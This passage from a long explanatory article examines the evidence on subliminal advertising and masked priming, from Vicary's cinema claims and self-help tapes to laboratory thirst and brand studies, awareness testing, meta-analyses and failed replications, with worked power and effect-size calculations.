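Greenwald and colleagues attributed the general rise in scores to a nonspecific placebo effect. That may explain part of the rise, but people also tend to do better on a memory test the second time, and volunteers who feel low at the start often feel better a month later anyway. To separate these causes, researchers need a group with no tape. Merikle and Skanes included one in *Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1992), which tested weight-loss tapes on overweight women who thought such tapes might work. One group had the commercial tapes, another had placebo tapes and a third had nothing. The researchers weighed everyone once a week and found no evidence that the commercial tapes helped.

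A defender of the tapes told Deseret News that "most people who use them feel they're effective". They may well feel that way, but the swapped labels show that people can feel the same about a tape made for a different purpose. An expert committee that reviewed the field in 1990 found "neither theoretical foundation nor experimental evidence" for the tapes, according to Psych Web's *Subliminal Perception*.

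The products in these trials may have failed because they contained no usable signal. Vokey thinks the messages on such tapes lie well below even the objective threshold, and Brannon and Brock recount that engineers found no speech on some of them. If no speech reached the listeners, the trials don't show what a faint but detectable voice would do. The reason a tape fails doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to buy it.

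### How many people does a test need?

A test that finds nothing is informative only if it had a good chance of finding something. Suppose again that one cinema patron in five normally buys popcorn, and that researchers compare one group that gets the flashes with an equally large group that doesn't. For the usual 80 per cent power and 5 per cent error rate, the number of people they need in each group is approximately

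$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ is the share who buy popcorn without the flashes and *p*₂ the share who buy it with them. The 1.96 comes from the error rate and the 0.84 from the power. Vicary's 57.5 per cent rise, if it came entirely from new buyers, would take the share from 20 to 31.5 per cent:

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16+0.2158)}{0.115^2} \approx 223$$

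So 446 people would be enough, less than half the average daily attendance Vicary claimed for his cinema. Detecting a smaller effect requires a much larger group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Rise in the number of buyers | Share buying with the flashes | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 57.5% | 31.5% | 223 |
| 18.1% | 23.6% | about 2,040 |
| 10% | 22% | about 6,500 |
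| 5% | 21% | about 25,500 |

The formula treats each person's decision as independent of everyone else's, which isn't true in a cinema. People at the same screening see the same film, come in from the same weather and stand in the same queue, and a couple may share a tub. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of people by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of people at each screening and *ρ* is the share of the variation in buying that comes from differences between screenings. If *ρ* is zero, the screenings are all alike and nothing changes. If it is 1, everyone at a screening does the same thing, and a full house tells the researchers no more than one person would.

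Even a small *ρ* greatly increases the number of people needed. With 200 people at each screening and a *ρ* of 0.02, the multiplier is almost 5. Detecting Vicary's popcorn effect would then take about 1,110 people in each group, or six screenings with the flashes and six without. Detecting a rise to 21 per cent would take about 127,000 people in each group, or more than 600 screenings of each kind.

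The tape trials had a similar limit. Pratkanis says that pooling the three runs gave enough power to detect "quite small effects". If about half of the 237 listeners had each kind of content, a simple comparison of their final scores would have had 80 per cent power to detect a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. That equals between five and six points on an IQ scale, which is not especially small. The researchers also had each person's starting scores, and adjusting for these could have made the comparison noticeably more precise.

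### The BBC's iced tea

Sample size was a worse problem for the BBC in 2015. Phil Tinline, guided by the psychologist Wolfgang Stroebe, wanted to find out whether an effect that Stroebe and other psychologists had reported in brand-choice experiments under controlled viewing would also appear with a public audience. BBC News' *Does subliminal advertising actually work?* recounts that they recruited 98 people from the audience of a radio science programme and told them the purpose only afterwards.

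Stroebe's earlier work suggested that the audience had to be thirsty and that the brand had to seem thirst-quenching. The team chose Lipton Iced Tea based on a survey, and the volunteers ate crisps on arrival to make them thirsty. Half of them got red blindfolds and half got black, and the team showed a three-minute clip from the spy drama *Spooks* twice, with a different half blindfolded each time. In one showing, the word "Lipton" appeared for 10 milliseconds every five seconds, or about 36 flashes totalling a little over a third of a second. Everyone then chose between Lipton and a mineral water.

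The blindfolds neatly solved a problem that had spoiled Vicary's comparison. Both groups were in the same room on the same day and had eaten the same crisps, so the weather and the occasion could not explain a difference between them. One small flaw is that whichever group watched second had already heard the soundtrack.

The group that saw the flashes chose Lipton slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the team then left out people who would have picked Lipton anyway or would never have picked it, the small difference reversed, which suggests it was random variation.

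With about 49 people in each group, the BBC could have reliably detected only a very large effect. If half of the unexposed group chose Lipton, the flashes would have had to raise that share to about 76 per cent for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. An increase like the one in the popcorn example, from 20 to 31.5 per cent, would have been statistically significant only about one time in four.

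Tinline acknowledged that the sample may have been too small and listed other possible reasons for the failure. Many volunteers said they weren't thirsty despite the crisps. The clip was short and included a brief shot of someone drinking water. The flashes may also have been too fast to have any effect, but people might have noticed slower ones. A cinema advertiser would face the same difficulties with much less control over the audience.

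### What the failures rule out

If the flashes raised popcorn buying from 20 to 31.5 per cent, a cinema test with 223 independent patrons in each group would miss the effect one time in five. If they did nothing, the test would correctly find no effect about 95 times in 100. Finding no effect is therefore nearly five times as likely if the flashes do nothing as it is if Vicary was right. Finding no effect in three independent tests is more than 100 times as likely if the flashes do nothing.

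Suppose the flashes raise buying only to 21 per cent. The same test will fail to detect the increase about 94 times in 100, almost as often as it would find no effect if the flashes did nothing. Even ten such results would therefore hardly change the odds of a tiny effect versus no effect.

The real tests lack such precise figures. Carpenter published no letter counts, the supervised test of Vicary's machine is known only from a late retelling, and the BBC's sample was too small to settle much. The tests also didn't all measure the same thing, so a viewer might ignore "phone now" and still respond to a message about food. The Indianapolis test deserves the most weight because it compared hidden messages about food with ordinary advertisements that sharply increased sales.

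Together, these failures still make an effect of Vicary's size very hard to believe. It would have had to occur in Fort Lee but not in Indianapolis or in the popcorn test supervised by an independent firm. Researchers often worry that unreported failures make the published record look too favourable. Here, a television station that could show its hidden messages worked would have had something valuable to sell advertisers, yet neither WTWO nor the CBC reported a success.

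All of these tests could have missed an effect as small as one extra popcorn buyer in every hundred patrons, which might still interest a cinema chain.

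## Laboratory experiments: can an unseen word change a choice?

Psychologists in a laboratory can control most of what spoiled the cinema and television tests. Everyone sits at the same distance from the same kind of screen, and the experimenter decides who gets which word. An effect too small to find in a cinema might show up in a laboratory.

### One trial, step by step

The usual method is masked priming. *Subliminal priming and persuasion* (Strahan, Spencer and Zanna, 2002) describes one version. Each student sat about 30 centimetres from a monitor and looked at an asterisk for one second. A prime such as "thirst" or "dry" then appeared for about 16 milliseconds at one of eight positions around the asterisk, and a row of x's covered the same spot for 102 milliseconds. A string of letters followed, and the student pressed a key to say whether it was a real word. Each student did this 39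 times, 26 of them with a prime and the rest with only the x's. Afterwards the experimenters measured what the students did, such as how much they drank. They also checked whether people could identify the primes.

The row of x's is the mask. Without it, the impression left by a short flash can outlast the flash, and people may read the word. *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion* (Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski, 1999) compares masking to putting pasta in cold water to stop it cooking, but adds that the comparison is imperfect because the brain goes on processing the word after the mask appears.

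The monitor limits how short the flash can be. Strahan's monitor redrew its picture 67 times a second, so its shortest flash was one redraw, or about 15 milliseconds. After 2000, the experiments on drinks and brands that reported an effect mostly used flashes of 10 to 23 milliseconds. Those flashes are 30 to 70 times as long as the 1/3000 of a second Vicary claimed, so even a clear laboratory success would not show that his flashes could have worked.

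### What debunking Vicary left open

By the early 1990s, laboratory work had given advertisers little encouragement. In 1970 the marketing researcher Del Hawkins reported that people felt thirstier after flashes of the word "Coke" than after flashes of a nonsense syllable. In 1989 he and Sharon Beatty repeated the experiment and found no such difference. Anthony Pratkanis and Elliot Aronson reviewed more than 150 articles from the mass media and more than 200 academic papers and, according to Strahan and colleagues, found no clear evidence that subliminal messages influence attitudes or behaviour.

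Pratkanis called the field cargo-cult science, the physicist Richard Feynman's phrase for work that has the outward forms of science, including careful-looking experiments, but lacks its scepticism. Timothy Moore, a psychologist at York University, was just as doubtful. Reason (2000) quotes his conclusion that recent reviews gave "very little evidence" that stimuli below people's subjective thresholds influence "motives, attitudes, beliefs, or choices".

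Epley and colleagues replied to Pratkanis in the *Skeptical Inquirer*, which had published his article. They accepted that Vicary's test was a hoax and that self-help tapes, backward messages in songs and words airbrushed onto ice cubes do not work. But they thought readers might wrongly conclude that nothing subliminal works, and described masked-priming experiments that seemed to show otherwise.

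In the octagon experiment by Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, viewers could not recognise the shapes they had already been shown, but they preferred them 60 per cent of the time. In another experiment, graduate students rated their own research ideas lower after a flash of their adviser's scowling face than after a flash of a smiling colleague. Steven Neuberg flashed words like "cutthroat" at people about to play a game in which they could cooperate or compete. Those already inclined to compete did so more strongly, while those inclined to cooperate behaved as before.

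*Is subliminal persuasion a myth?* (Pratkanis, Epley and colleagues, 2007), a chapter in a debate textbook, presents the two articles as "yes" and "no" answers to its title, but the writers disagreed less than this format suggests. Epley and colleagues said the evidence on behaviour "falls short of extraordinary", and that influence from a faint stimulus would probably be weak compared with everything else competing for a shopper's attention. They drew no conclusion about whether subliminal advertising works, and said only that no one had shown it to be impossible. Moore's "very little evidence" isn't a claim that it is impossible either.

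They were right that discrediting Vicary's figures removes one reason to believe in the effect but isn't evidence against it. Their own evidence was weaker. Most of the studies they cited counted a stimulus as subliminal if people couldn't name it, but someone who glimpsed half a word might also be unable to name it. They also cited a study in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Those words were visible, but the study was meant to show that people can be unaware of what influences them. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that independent preregistered repeats, for which researchers recorded their hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data, have largely failed to reproduce such results.

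### Making people thirsty first

Strahan and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts at persuasion had failed because the hidden message didn't match anything people wanted at the time. They asked 81 students to go three hours without food or drink and gave them cookies to taste. Half the students then drank as much water as they liked, and the others got none. During the word task, some students received the primes "thirst" and "dry", and others received "pirate" and "won". Everyone then tasted two Kool-Aid drinks made too sweet to be very refreshing, and the researchers later measured how much each student drank.

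The students who received the thirst words drank more but did not rate themselves as significantly thirstier. If the words worked, they seem to have done so without making the students feel noticeably thirstier.

The researchers concluded that the words worked mainly on thirsty people, but the data only weakly support this. The thirst words made a significant difference among thirsty students and no detectable difference among the others. To show that thirst matters, the researchers needed to show that the words had a larger effect on thirsty students than on the others. The gap between the two effects was not significant, since chance alone would produce one at least that big about 15 per cent of the time. They also found that thirsty students shown thirst words drank more on average than students in the other three groups combined, but that group would also drink the most if thirst and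 the hidden words each increased drinking independently.

In a second experiment, 35 thirsty students read printed advertisements for two invented sports drinks. Super-Quencher was advertised as relieving thirst, and PowerPro as replacing electrolytes. The students then divided nine discount coupons between the two drinks. Of those who had been shown the thirst words, 76 per cent took more coupons for Super-Quencher, compared with 42 per cent of the others. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the gap amounts to about six people.

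Students in this experiment learned about Super-Quencher from an ordinary advertisement. The flashed words apparently made that advertisement more persuasive, but they named no product, unlike a flashed order to eat popcorn.

The team ran the coupon experiment twice more, with 69 and 57 people. Across all three runs, 70 per cent of the people shown thirst words favoured Super-Quencher, compared with 50 per cent of the others. In the 69-person run, the researchers also showed some people the words for 300 milliseconds, long enough to notice. Among people shown thirst words in that run, 66 per cent favoured Super-Quencher when the words were visible and 64 per cent when they were hidden. On these figures, an advertiser would have gained nothing by hiding the words, but with about 17 people in each group, the true difference could easily have been 30 points in either direction.

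Several of the main results only just reached significance. From the reported statistics, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 4.8 per cent of the time for drinking, 3.7 per cent for persuasion by the Super-Quencher advertisement, and 4 per cent for ratings of the drink in the 57-person run. If a study has 80 per cent power to detect a real effect, only about one significant result in twelve should fall between 3 and 5 per cent. Three such results could be bad luck, but low power combined with some favourable choices in the analysis would also explain them.

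### Lipton Ice

Vicary claimed to have sold a particular brand, which is harder than making people want a drink. In 2001 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues flashed "cola" and "drink" at students during an attention test and then offered them cola or mineral water. According to Scientific American, the students were more likely to ask for a drink but no more likely to ask for cola. A year later, Joel and Grant Cooper hid the word "thirsty" and pictures of cola cans in an episode of *The Simpsons*, and viewers reported feeling thirstier than people who saw the ordinary episode.

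In the same article, Wolfgang Stroebe suggests why flashing the brand name made no difference. Thirsty people tend to choose the first drink that comes to mind, and for many students that was already Coca-Cola, so flashing its name couldn't make them think of it any sooner. A drink that people knew and liked but didn't usually think of first could gain more.

*Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006) reports two experiments with Lipton Ice, a brand of iced tea. During a computer task, the researchers flashed the brand's name 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each time. For the control group, they flashed "Npeic Tol", a meaningless string made from nearly the same letters. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. In the first experiment, the researchers asked people how thirsty they were. In the second, they made half the participants thirsty with something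 salty.

| Share choosing Lipton Ice in the second experiment | Brand name flashed | Nonsense flashed |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | more than 80% | 30% |
| Not thirsty | about 50% | 20% |

Among thirsty people, this is an increase of more than 160 per cent, nearly three times the rise Vicary claimed for popcorn. Stroebe's percentages also show a gap of about 30 points among people who weren't thirsty. If these figures are accurate, thirst strengthened the effect but wasn't necessary for it, contrary to the usual summary that the flashes worked only on thirsty people.

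In 2011 Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues reported that the flashes worked only on thirsty people who liked Lipton Ice but did not drink it regularly. People who named it as their favourite drink did not respond. Stroebe also describes an experiment in which the brand name appeared during a funny scene from *Madagascar* or a disturbing one from *Trainspotting*. Thirsty viewers chose Lipton Ice more often after the funny scene and less often after the disturbing one.

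Verwijmeren's group later found that a warning could protect people. The British Psychological Society reports that the experiment used 173 students and a brand name flashed for 17 milliseconds. In January 1958 Vicary had recommended that broadcasters announce his technique before using it. On this evidence, the announcement might have made the advertisement ineffective.

These experiments all measured a choice made soon after the flashes. In 2015 Laura Smarandescu and Terence Shimp published three studies meant to be closer to real shopping. Hidden flashes of a less popular brand made thirsty people more willing to buy it and affected what they chose in a simulated store. But the effect disappeared when there was a delay between the flashes and the choice. A television advertiser could therefore not use such flashes to influence next Saturday's shopping, though a cinema advertiser might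 avoid the delay by flashing the message just before the interval.

### Tired students and unfamiliar logos

*The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain* (Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues, 2009) tested the idea with tiredness instead of thirst. At Saarland University in Germany, 64 students played a computer game in which a small green figure jumped over campfires and collected money. The program flashed one of two invented logos for 10 milliseconds at a time. During breaks, students could eat dextrose pills, sugar tablets that people take to help them concentrate, from two bowls, each labelled with one of the logos.

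The more tired the students said they were, the more pills they ate from the bowl with the flashed logo compared with the other bowl. Each logo was flashed to about half the students, so the result can't have come from one logo being more attractive. The researchers also counted the pills students ate, which is better evidence than asking people what they would buy. However, they measured tiredness instead of causing it, and tired students may have differed in other ways.

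The logos were also new to everyone, so it is hard to argue that people must already know the brand. A preference between two unfamiliar logos may be easier to change than one between two familiar drinks, and the Lipton experiments may simply show that habits are hard to change.

Taken at face value, the studies suggest that a hidden brand name works best when people already have a need, have no settled habit of meeting it with another product, and can choose immediately. These conditions make sense, but they also make failed replications easier to explain away. Defenders of the theory can say that the participants weren't thirsty enough, or liked the brand too much or too little. Replication Index criticizes psychologists for doing this with the slow-walking effect, publishing failed replications as discoveries of conditions on which the effect depended. To avoid this, researchers need to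 state the conditions in advance and test them on enough people.

### A larger repeat

Brannon and Brock had described subliminal persuasion research as a play in three acts: somebody observes an effect in the field, somebody else demonstrates it in a laboratory, and then researchers fail to reproduce it. Bermeitinger and colleagues ended their paper by saying that the third act needed to be rewritten.

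Huestegge's conference poster from the University of Würzburg, *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, reports a repeat that followed the original design. The researchers first made some of 230 people thirstier than others and flashed either the name of a well-known drink or a comparable non-word. Some of the results suggested that the brand name had an effect. The researchers then tested 146 more people, all in the high-thirst condition, where the effect should have been strongest, and found no effect.

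Repeating only the critical condition is a good way to follow up an ambiguous result because it leaves less room for luck. A first experiment offers many possible comparisons, and one of them may look promising by chance. The poster's abstract doesn't mention preregistration, but the first experiment gave the second a clear prediction to test.

If the researchers split the 146 people evenly and offered a simple choice between two drinks, the experiment had about a 70 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, the size of Strahan's pooled effect. It would almost certainly have detected a rise from 30 to 80 per cent, like the one among thirsty people in the Lipton experiment. Its failure to find an effect is therefore strong evidence that the Lipton result doesn't replicate in other laboratories at anything near its original size, but weaker evidence against a smaller effect.

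The published successes mostly come from small samples, and the Lipton studies share several researchers. The BBC's audience test, which Stroebe advised, used the same brand and also found no significant effect. A small effect under favourable conditions is still possible, but these experiments do not establish one.

### How do experimenters know that nobody saw the word?

A forced-choice test does not rely on what people are willing to report. Strahan and colleagues gave one to 46 people who had not taken part in the drinking experiment. After each trial, participants chose the hidden word from four options, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They chose the thirst words on 24.6 per cent of the trials in which those words had appeared and 26.1 per cent of matched trials in which they had not. These results give no sign that anyone could read the hidden words.

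The layout of the screen makes that unsurprising. The primes appeared 7.6 centimetres from the asterisk and were about one degree across, or roughly half a centimetre at a viewing distance of 30 centimetres. Anyone can try reading a printed word that small while staring at a point 7.6 centimetres to one side of it. If those measurements are right, plausibly nobody consciously read "thirst", but the students' eyes may also have picked up little of the word. The visible version stayed on the screen for 300 milliseconds, which gave the students time to look directly at it.

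Bermeitinger and colleagues thought the awareness test in the Lipton study was too weak. Karremans and colleagues had asked a separate group of people to report the flashed word, which is harder than recognising it among alternatives. They had also flashed the word for 23 milliseconds, which is fairly long for a hidden flash. In other experiments, some people had done well on detection tests with flashes of only 17 milliseconds. Some of the Lipton participants may therefore have glimpsed the name.

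In their own study, Bermeitinger and colleagues tested the people who had played the game. They told them about the hidden logos, flashed one of the two under the same conditions, and asked which it was, repeating this 50 times. The natural score for such a test is d-prime, with "logo A" answers counting as hits when logo A appeared and as false alarms when logo B did. Someone who gets 60 per cent right for each logo has a score of

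$$d' = z(0.6) - z(0.4) \approx 0.25 - (-0.25) \approx 0.5$$

The formula doesn't work if the share of hits or of false alarms is exactly zero or one, because *z* is then infinite. This happens, for example, when a participant clicks on the same logo all 50 times. Some of the students' results had this problem, so the researchers used a related score called A-prime, on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The average was 0.47, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so the group as a whole showed no ability to tell the logos apart.

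Many awareness tests are too weak to establish that participants were unaware. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a pooled analysis of 67 experiments on a different kind of unconscious learning. None of the experiments had found significant awareness on its own, but the pooled results showed it. On average, the experiments' awareness tests had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting it.

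### Keeping only the people who scored at chance

When a group does slightly better than guessing on the awareness test, researchers often exclude everyone who scored above chance and look for priming among the rest. If the word still affected those people, its influence appears to have been unconscious. Shanks argues that this method is a mistake, because a person's score on a short test is partly luck.

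Suppose the test has 20 trials with two options each, and someone truly identifies the prime 60 per cent of the time. On average, that person will get 12 right, but the chance of getting 10 or fewer is

$$P(X \le 10) = \sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{20-k} \approx 0.24$$

The researchers will therefore count this person as unaware in about 24 per cent of tests. Some researchers use a looser rule and remove only people who score significantly above chance. With 20 trials, that means at least 15 right, so they would keep the same person about 87 per cent of the time.

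| Trials in the test | Chance of scoring half or fewer | Chance of not scoring significantly above half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 87% |
| 50 | 10% | 66% |
| 100 | 3% | 38% |

In a hypothetical experiment with 100 people, half see nothing and are unaffected by the prime. The other half identify it 60 per cent of the time, and it speeds up their responses by 30 milliseconds. Nobody has an unconscious response. If the researchers keep everyone with 10 or fewer correct answers out of 20, they will keep about 29 of the people who saw nothing and 12 of those who saw something. The average speed-up in this supposedly unaware group will be about 9 milliseconds, which the researchers could easily mistake for unconscious priming.

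The general problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of people who are extreme on one measure to be less extreme on another. If one converts each measure to standard deviations above or below its average, the expected relationship is

$$z_{\text{priming}} = r \times z_{\text{awareness}}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two measures. Noise in either one lowers *r*. When *r* is 0.28, as in one of Shanks's simulations, people 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness should be only about 0.36 below average on priming. Shanks simulated 200 participants with an average priming effect of 101 milliseconds. Those who scored at or below chance on awareness still had an average effect of 64 milliseconds.

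Researchers can make the same error by selecting trials instead of people. Shanks lists Peirce and Jastrow's 1884 study among the early examples. On some judgments that Peirce gave a confidence of zero, he may have had a faint impression that he would have rated 1 on another occasion.

Psychologists still disagree about how serious this problem is. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, used their own simulations to argue that Shanks had overestimated it. Other researchers defended him in a reply, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, accepted his criticism and proposed a correction. They estimated how large an effect would appear if it came entirely from aware people misclassified as unaware, then checked whether the observed effect was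 larger.

They also checked the awareness tests from 18 experiments by splitting each person's trials in half and comparing the two scores. The halves agreed well enough to meet a common standard of reliability in only four experiments. Low agreement is partly what one should expect if the masking worked, because when nobody can see the prime, people's scores differ only by luck, and luck in one half of a test doesn't predict luck in the other.

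In *The theologian and the black cat in a dark room*, Morey favours studying how performance changes across the whole range of awareness, instead of focusing on people with near-zero awareness. This is more complicated, but researchers don't have to decide from a few guesses who saw nothing.

The selection error doesn't explain the thirst and tiredness results. Strahan and colleagues tested awareness in different people, so they had no scores by which to select participants from the main experiment. Bermeitinger and colleagues analysed everyone regardless of their awareness scores, and the result was essentially the same when they left out the six students whose answers looked least like guessing. Only three of the 61 students in the analysis had scores that differed significantly from guessing, which is the number expected by chance.

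## Pooled studies and repeat experiments on priming

Most of the experiments on thirst, drinks and brands had too few participants to settle anything individually. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. One researcher may count coupons while another times key presses, so the analyst first puts every result on a common scale, usually

$$d = \frac{\text{average with the cue} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

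If *d* is 0.35, a random person who got the cue will score higher than a random person who didn't about 60 per cent of the time. If *d* is zero, it's 50 per cent. The analyst then averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise studies:

$$\bar d = \frac{\sum w_i d_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\text{SE}_i^2}$$

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. It is about a third as large in a study of 400 people as in one of 40, so the bigger study counts about ten times as much.

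### How missing studies inflate the average

The formula works only if the available studies are a fair sample of all the studies people ran. They often aren't, because journals prefer significant results and researchers tend not to write up experiments in which they found no effect.

Suppose 1,000 teams each test a cue that does nothing, with 25 people in the cue group and 25 in the control group. By chance, about 25 teams will get a significant result in the direction they predicted. In groups this small, a difference has to exceed about 0.57 to be significant, so these lucky results will average about 0.7. The other 975 will average just below zero. If journals print all 25 successes and only 24 of the rest, an analyst who finds every published study will get

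$$\bar d \approx \frac{25 \times 0.69 + 24 \times (-0.02)}{49} \approx 0.34$$

This case is extreme because it requires 951 unpublished failures, but researchers can also produce false successes with fewer studies. A team that measures four unrelated outcomes and reports only the best one will get a significant result in the predicted direction about one time in ten, instead of one in forty.

### Hidden advertisements and choice

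*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) pooled 23 results from nine articles on whether hidden words or pictures affected which product or advertisement people preferred. The average effect was 0.0045, or practically zero. Two results stood out because hidden sexual images in advertisements for beer and cheese seemed to make the advertisements less popular. Without those two, the average was 0.12, which Trappey compared to raising a success rate from 47 to 53 per cent and still considered negligible.

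Dropping the two most negative results raises the average, so 0.12 may be too high. But one entry in Trappey's table looks wrong. He gives a whisky advertisement an effect of −0.29 but marks it as a significant result in favour of subliminal advertising. If the minus sign is the mistake, the average rises to about 0.06 for all 23 results and to about 0.2 without the two outliers.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because ten of the results apparently come from the same 106 people, whom Trappey counts as 1,060. He had to leave out Vicary's cinema test and the Indianapolis television test because neither reported the statistics he needed, so his average doesn't directly measure the effect of advertising on the public. On this evidence, hidden advertisements have at most a small effect on choice in the laboratory.

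### Why word recognition is different

Masked priming of words has a much better record. A flash of "cat", for example, helps people respond faster to "dog". In 2009 Eva Van den Bussche and colleagues published a meta-analysis of such experiments. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the average effect in that meta-analysis as 0.80, based on 88 results, and reports that effects were not significantly larger in small studies than in big ones. They should have been larger if many small studies with failed results had gone unpublished.

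These experiments can also detect small effects with few participants, because each person responds many times after related primes and many times after unrelated ones. Suppose a related prime speeds up everyone's responses by 15 milliseconds, each person's response times vary by about 100 milliseconds from trial to trial, and average response times vary by about as much from person to person. To detect the effect reliably, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group if each person responded only once, but only about ten people in total if each did 100 trials of each kind.

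That helps explain why, according to *Priming of Social Distance*, hundreds of laboratories have directly replicated the version with visible words, in which reading "doctor" helps people recognise "nurse". It also means that 0.80 isn't comparable with an effect on behaviour, because averaging many trials removes most of the noise and a difference of a few milliseconds can then produce a large *d*.

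Some participants in the masked experiments may have glimpsed the primes. *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* reports that Markus Kiefer checked for this and found that people who were better at identifying the masked words did not show more priming. This is reassuring, although an unreliable awareness test could hide such a relationship.

### Can a word change what people do?

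*From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) pooled 352 results from 133 studies of whether words could change behaviour, such as how many puzzles people solved or how much they ate. The average effect was 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model. Only 28 per cent of the studies used subliminal words. In the others, people could read the words, usually as part of a puzzle, but researchers expected them not to notice the words' influence.

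The results showed clear signs of selective publication. Published results averaged 0.38 and unpublished ones 0.10. Weingarten and colleagues tried a correction that adds imaginary studies to balance a lopsided set of results. One version lowered the average to about 0.3 and another to 0.21.

They also calculated that it would take 57,426 unpublished null results to make the average non-significant. This method can overstate how secure a finding is, because it assumes that the missing studies average zero, whereas removing the lucky successes leaves a set that averages slightly below zero. For the imaginary cue that does nothing, the method would require about 1,150 missing studies, far above the usual safety threshold of 255, even though only 951 are missing.

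The typical study had about 24 people in each group, which gave it only a 20 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.33. Weingarten and colleagues point out that four out of five repeats of that size would fail even if the effect were real. They are right to warn about small repeats, but the original studies were just as small, so most of them should have failed too.

In 2022 Sotola reanalysed the same literature with z-curve, a method that uses the spread of significant results to estimate how often exact repeats would succeed. The estimate was 12.4 per cent, according to Replication Index, a blog that has long criticised priming research. This is not far below the 20 per cent power that Weingarten and colleagues had calculated.

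Dai and colleagues' meta-analysis is newer and larger, with 862 results from 351 studies, and it includes cues such as money and religion. The average effect was 0.37, but this estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the missing studies.

| Assumption or correction | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| Correction for exaggerated effects in small studies, milder version | 0.29 |
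| The same correction, stronger version | 0.15 |
| Severe selection for significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Severe selection for significant results in the predicted direction only | 0.03 |

Dai and colleagues think selection in either direction is more realistic, because their data include many negative effects. This is debatable, because a researcher who predicts that the word "achieve" will help people solve puzzles can more easily publish a success than a significant result in the opposite direction. Another of their methods still gave 0.14 under very severe selection, so the corrections alone cannot settle the matter. Thirteen results from preregistered studies averaged 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.22.

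Subliminal words had larger average effects than visible ones in both meta-analyses (0.41 versus 0.29 in Weingarten and colleagues' data, and 0.41 versus 0.36 in Dai and colleagues' data), though neither difference was significant. This pattern is odd if the words cause the effects, since a word people can read should normally affect them more than one they can barely detect. But if the averages mostly reflect how big a difference a small study needed to get published, the type of cue shouldn't matter much. The comparison isn't conclusive, because people might also resist a cue they notice.

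### The slow walkers and the stopwatch

The most famous claims about unnoticed cues come from a 1996 paper by John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows. In one experiment, students who unscrambled sentences containing words about rudeness were more likely to interrupt a conversation afterwards. In another, students who unscrambled sentences containing words about old age walked more slowly afterwards. The students could read all of these words but were supposedly unaware of their influence. Only the third experiment used a subliminal cue. The researchers flashed pictures of Black men's faces, and participants then reacted more aggressively when the experimenter asked them to start again after a supposed computer error.

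In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the walking experiment in Brussels. Bargh's team had timed the walk with a stopwatch, and the experimenter handing out the sentences might have known which students had the words about old age. Doyen and colleagues timed the walk with hidden infrared sensors and put the sentences in envelopes. Among the 120 students, those who read words about old age took 6.27 seconds on average, and the others took 6.39.

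They then ran the experiment again with 50 students and ten new experimenters. They told half the experimenters to expect students who had read the old-age words to walk slowly, and the other half to expect them to walk fast. The first person each experimenter tested was an actor posing as a student, who walked at the speed the experimenter had been told to expect. The experimenters timed the walks by stopwatch, believing the sensors were unreliable.

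| Experimenter's expectation and timing method | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Slow, sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Fast, stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |
| Fast, sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |

The experimenters who expected fast walking recorded it on their stopwatches, but the sensors did not detect it. Those who expected slow walking were partly right, because the sensors also detected a difference. They may have influenced the students without meaning to, perhaps by moving or speaking more slowly themselves.

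The stopwatch errors are a clear warning, but the evidence that expectations changed how people walked is weaker. According to the sensors, the old-age words slowed students by 0.43 seconds with one set of experimenters and 0.06 seconds with the other. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between the two slowdowns about one time in eight.

The students may also have been partly aware of the influence. In the first experiment, only four of those who had read the old-age words mentioned old people when asked about the sentences. But when the group had to choose among pictures of four kinds of people, they picked the old person more often than chance.

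Weingarten and colleagues object that the 120-student Brussels repeat had only a 44 per cent chance of detecting an average-sized priming effect. That is true, but Bargh's team had reported a much larger effect. They ran the walking experiment twice, with 60 students in total, so a difference in either run had to be at least about 0.75 standard deviations to reach significance. The Brussels repeat would have detected an effect that size about 98 per cent of the time.

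### Kahneman's letter and the "professor" experiment

In 2012 Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, sent priming researchers an email that soon leaked. He told them that, "right or wrong", their field was now "the poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research". He listed recent frauds, failed replications and a growing belief that researchers were leaving failures unpublished. According to Replication Index, he encouraged them to repeat their own famous studies, but leading researchers were reluctant.

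Bargh had argued that year that meta-analysis was the way to answer questions about replicability. But Kahneman had pointed out in his letter that unpublished failures undermine meta-analyses too. New experiments avoid this problem if researchers promise to publish them whatever the result.

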